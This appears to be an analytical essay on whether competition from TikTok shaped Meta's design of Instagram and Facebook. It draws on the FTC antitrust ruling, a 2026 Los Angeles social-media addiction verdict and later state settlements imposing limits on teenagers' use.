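The judge found that Meta's apps had "continuously improved". He pointed to their many new features and Meta's spending on research, and he did not believe that anyone would prefer the versions of ten years ago. This is weak evidence that users benefited, because a company can also add features and spend heavily on research to make an app harder to stop using.

In Meta's own surveys, users had become less satisfied with its apps and less likely to think them good for the world. The judge gave these results little weight because they mostly followed news about Meta. For example, scores rose when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give much of his wealth to charity. Scores also differed widely between countries, although the apps were the same. Those are good reasons to distrust the surveys, but without the surveys the court had little evidence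 other than people's behaviour.

In one test, Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld it from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The average visit was therefore about a third longer (1.48/1.10 = 1.35), which accounts for most of the extra time.

The judge saw this as a company "giving its customers what they want". But Kleinberg and colleagues' model also predicts longer visits when content becomes more moreish, so the rise in time does not show whether the judge was right. The drop in people leaving is better evidence for the judge's view, because people whom Reels had made worse off overall would have more reason to quit. However, that drop was much smaller than the rise in time.

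Meta also ran an experiment on friends' posts, which users say in surveys they want more of. Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some feeds and cut it by 20% in others. Time on Facebook hardly changed. The judge concluded that people do not want these posts as much as they claim. But people may value the posts without spending more time on the app because of them. A platform that ranks posts to maximize time spent would then have no reason to supply more, even if doing so did it no harm.

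Instagram might not have been able to show many more friends' posts anyway, because people now post less in public and send more private messages. According to an Instagram presentation, the app was running out of friends' posts to show, and the ranking algorithm was unlikely to have caused the decline.

Advertising matches the models of addictive platforms more closely. Meta records how each user reacts to advertisements and shows more of them to people who are less likely to cut their use in response. The judge reasoned that Meta had probably been showing as many as its users would tolerate. Platforms in Ichihashi and Kim's model similarly raise addictiveness until the user is about to leave. However, the ruling establishes this only for advertisements, which people mind fairly little.

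The court ruled that the FTC had not met its burden of proving that Meta holds a monopoly today, which is narrower than finding that competition works well. Boasberg wrote that Meta would not hold a monopoly even if YouTube did not count as a competitor (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). He left open whether Meta's apps, though better than before, are worse than they would be with more competition. After the decision, the FTC said it was considering its options.

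### The Los Angeles verdict

Four months later, on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury considering some of the same products found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, knew the designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM, blamed the apps for her anxiety, distorted body image and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

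The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment. It held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to ignore the content KGM saw. They considered features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube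 argued it is closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched Shorts for an average of one minute a day.

The jury did not have to decide why the companies had chosen these features. A platform with no competitors could lose such a case on the same evidence, and no platform could use even intense competitive pressure as an excuse. The 70–30 split divides responsibility for one person's injuries and does not measure how much competition either company faced.

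Some of the evidence concerns rivals or the value of young users. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes two internal Meta documents that the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury. In one, the author argued that winning over teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens". The other reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

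The second document shows that Meta compared its hold on children with its rivals'. But Meta's fourfold lead suggests that those rivals were not close to taking 11-year-olds away, so the document is weak evidence that competition forced Meta to act as it did. Meta may have wanted to recruit future teenagers early because of rivalry, or simply because long-term users are valuable. The News International's *'Addictive by design'* reports testimony that Meta prioritized young people because they were more likely to stay for years.

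Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta knew children under 13 were using its apps, and said he wished the company had become better at identifying them sooner. Mosseri described extreme use as "problematic" but denied that it amounted to addiction.

### Trials that ended in settlements

Several other cases were due to test these claims in the second half of 2026, but none produced a verdict:

- Another young plaintiff's case was due for trial in August. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled beforehand, and the plaintiff then dropped the remaining claims against Meta.
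- On August 18, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, before a judge and an advisory jury. Meta settled eight days later, the day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg could.
- In late October, jury selection began in Los Angeles for a trial over claims by two teenagers. Snap, the last company left, settled on November 2, as *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports.

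*Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that settling shields executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from becoming public. Which documents have come out therefore depends on what lawyers chose to use and which cases companies chose to settle.

A condition in the Oakland settlement is the most useful new evidence on rivalry from these cases. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, including a separate deal with Texas, and admitted no wrongdoing. About $12.7 billion of this is firm, according to Mekelburg in *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement*. Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and they and Snap accept similar restrictions for teenagers.

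The restrictions on Meta include a two-hour daily limit and a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed. If rivals accept equivalent rules, Meta will lower the daily limit and extend the night-time block, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

Meta would thus pay more if its competitors also settled. Binding them would raise the states' total by about 42%, which gives the states a strong reason to try. The arrangement fits the situation in Ichihashi and Kim's model in which every platform would gain from a common limit but none wants to adopt one alone. Meta loses less from a two-hour limit if teenagers who reach it cannot switch to TikTok. The arrangement could also be ordinary bargaining, since a company that has to pay and change its products would like its competitors to do the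 same.

The agreement leaves much of the disputed design in place. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) notes that the engagement-ranked feed remains the default for teenagers and that infinite scroll is still allowed. If the rivals do not sign, researchers could compare the time teenagers spend on Meta's apps with the time they spend on the rivals' unrestricted apps. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a former industry researcher who is concerned that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

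### Did TikTok cause the change?

The evidence for rivalry is the timing of Meta's response and the revenue it put at risk. Meta copied TikTok's format within two years of TikTok's American launch, when Meta's analysts were blaming TikTok for lost user time. TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels, which carries fewer advertisements, would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss unless it expects to lose more by not responding.

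In 2018, Facebook was debating whether to invest more in video, which might take users' time away from its existing products. After a YouTube outage that year increased Facebook use, one executive wrote that YouTube "cannibalizes us already". The judge found that this evidence helped persuade the company to spend billions on video.

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a minute on the old feed earns 1 cent and a minute of short video earns 0.6 cents.

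| Situation | Keep the old feed | Add short video |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 minutes: 60 cents | 20 minutes of feed, 60 of video: 56 cents |
| A rival offers short video | 40 minutes: 40 cents | 20 minutes of feed, 50 of video: 50 cents |

Without a rival, the company keeps the old feed, since video would replace minutes that earn more. Once a rival is taking those minutes, adding video increases the company's earnings. But if better advertising raised the earnings from video to 0.8 cents, the company would add it even without a rival, because it would then earn 68 cents. In this example, competition leads the company to add video sooner than it otherwise might.

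Much of the court's explanation does not concern competition. Boasberg lists six causes, and TikTok is the fifth. The others are the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms, outdated lists of friends and a growing reluctance to post in public. He does not say how much each contributed. The causes also overlap, since in his account the first four made an app like TikTok possible.

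Users' tastes therefore explain part of the change, but the platforms' actions also affected those tastes. According to the judge, the other five developments helped cause the decline in public posting, and that decline reinforced them. Someone whose feed is full of strangers' videos has less reason to post a holiday photo there, and each missing photo leaves more room for videos. The Reels test shows that people watch more when Meta offers this format, but not that they would have asked for it. TikTok was already available during the test, so some of the 48% may be time that Reels won back from TikTok.

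Even without rivals, Meta would have wanted more of people's time because it sells advertising. The judge describes maximising that time as Meta's goal. Phones and algorithms would also have improved. The records best fit an account in which these conditions made short video attractive and TikTok led Meta to adopt it sooner and more completely. No document can establish how much later Meta would have adopted short video on its own.

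Competition from TikTok is a poor explanation for the older features at issue in the Los Angeles trial. KGM's age implies that she started using YouTube in about 2012 and Instagram in about 2015, before TikTok reached the United States. She testified that her anxiety and depression began when she was 10, which was also before TikTok's arrival. Meta and YouTube had other competitors in those years, but the evidence reported from the trial does not connect autoplay or endless feeds to any of them.
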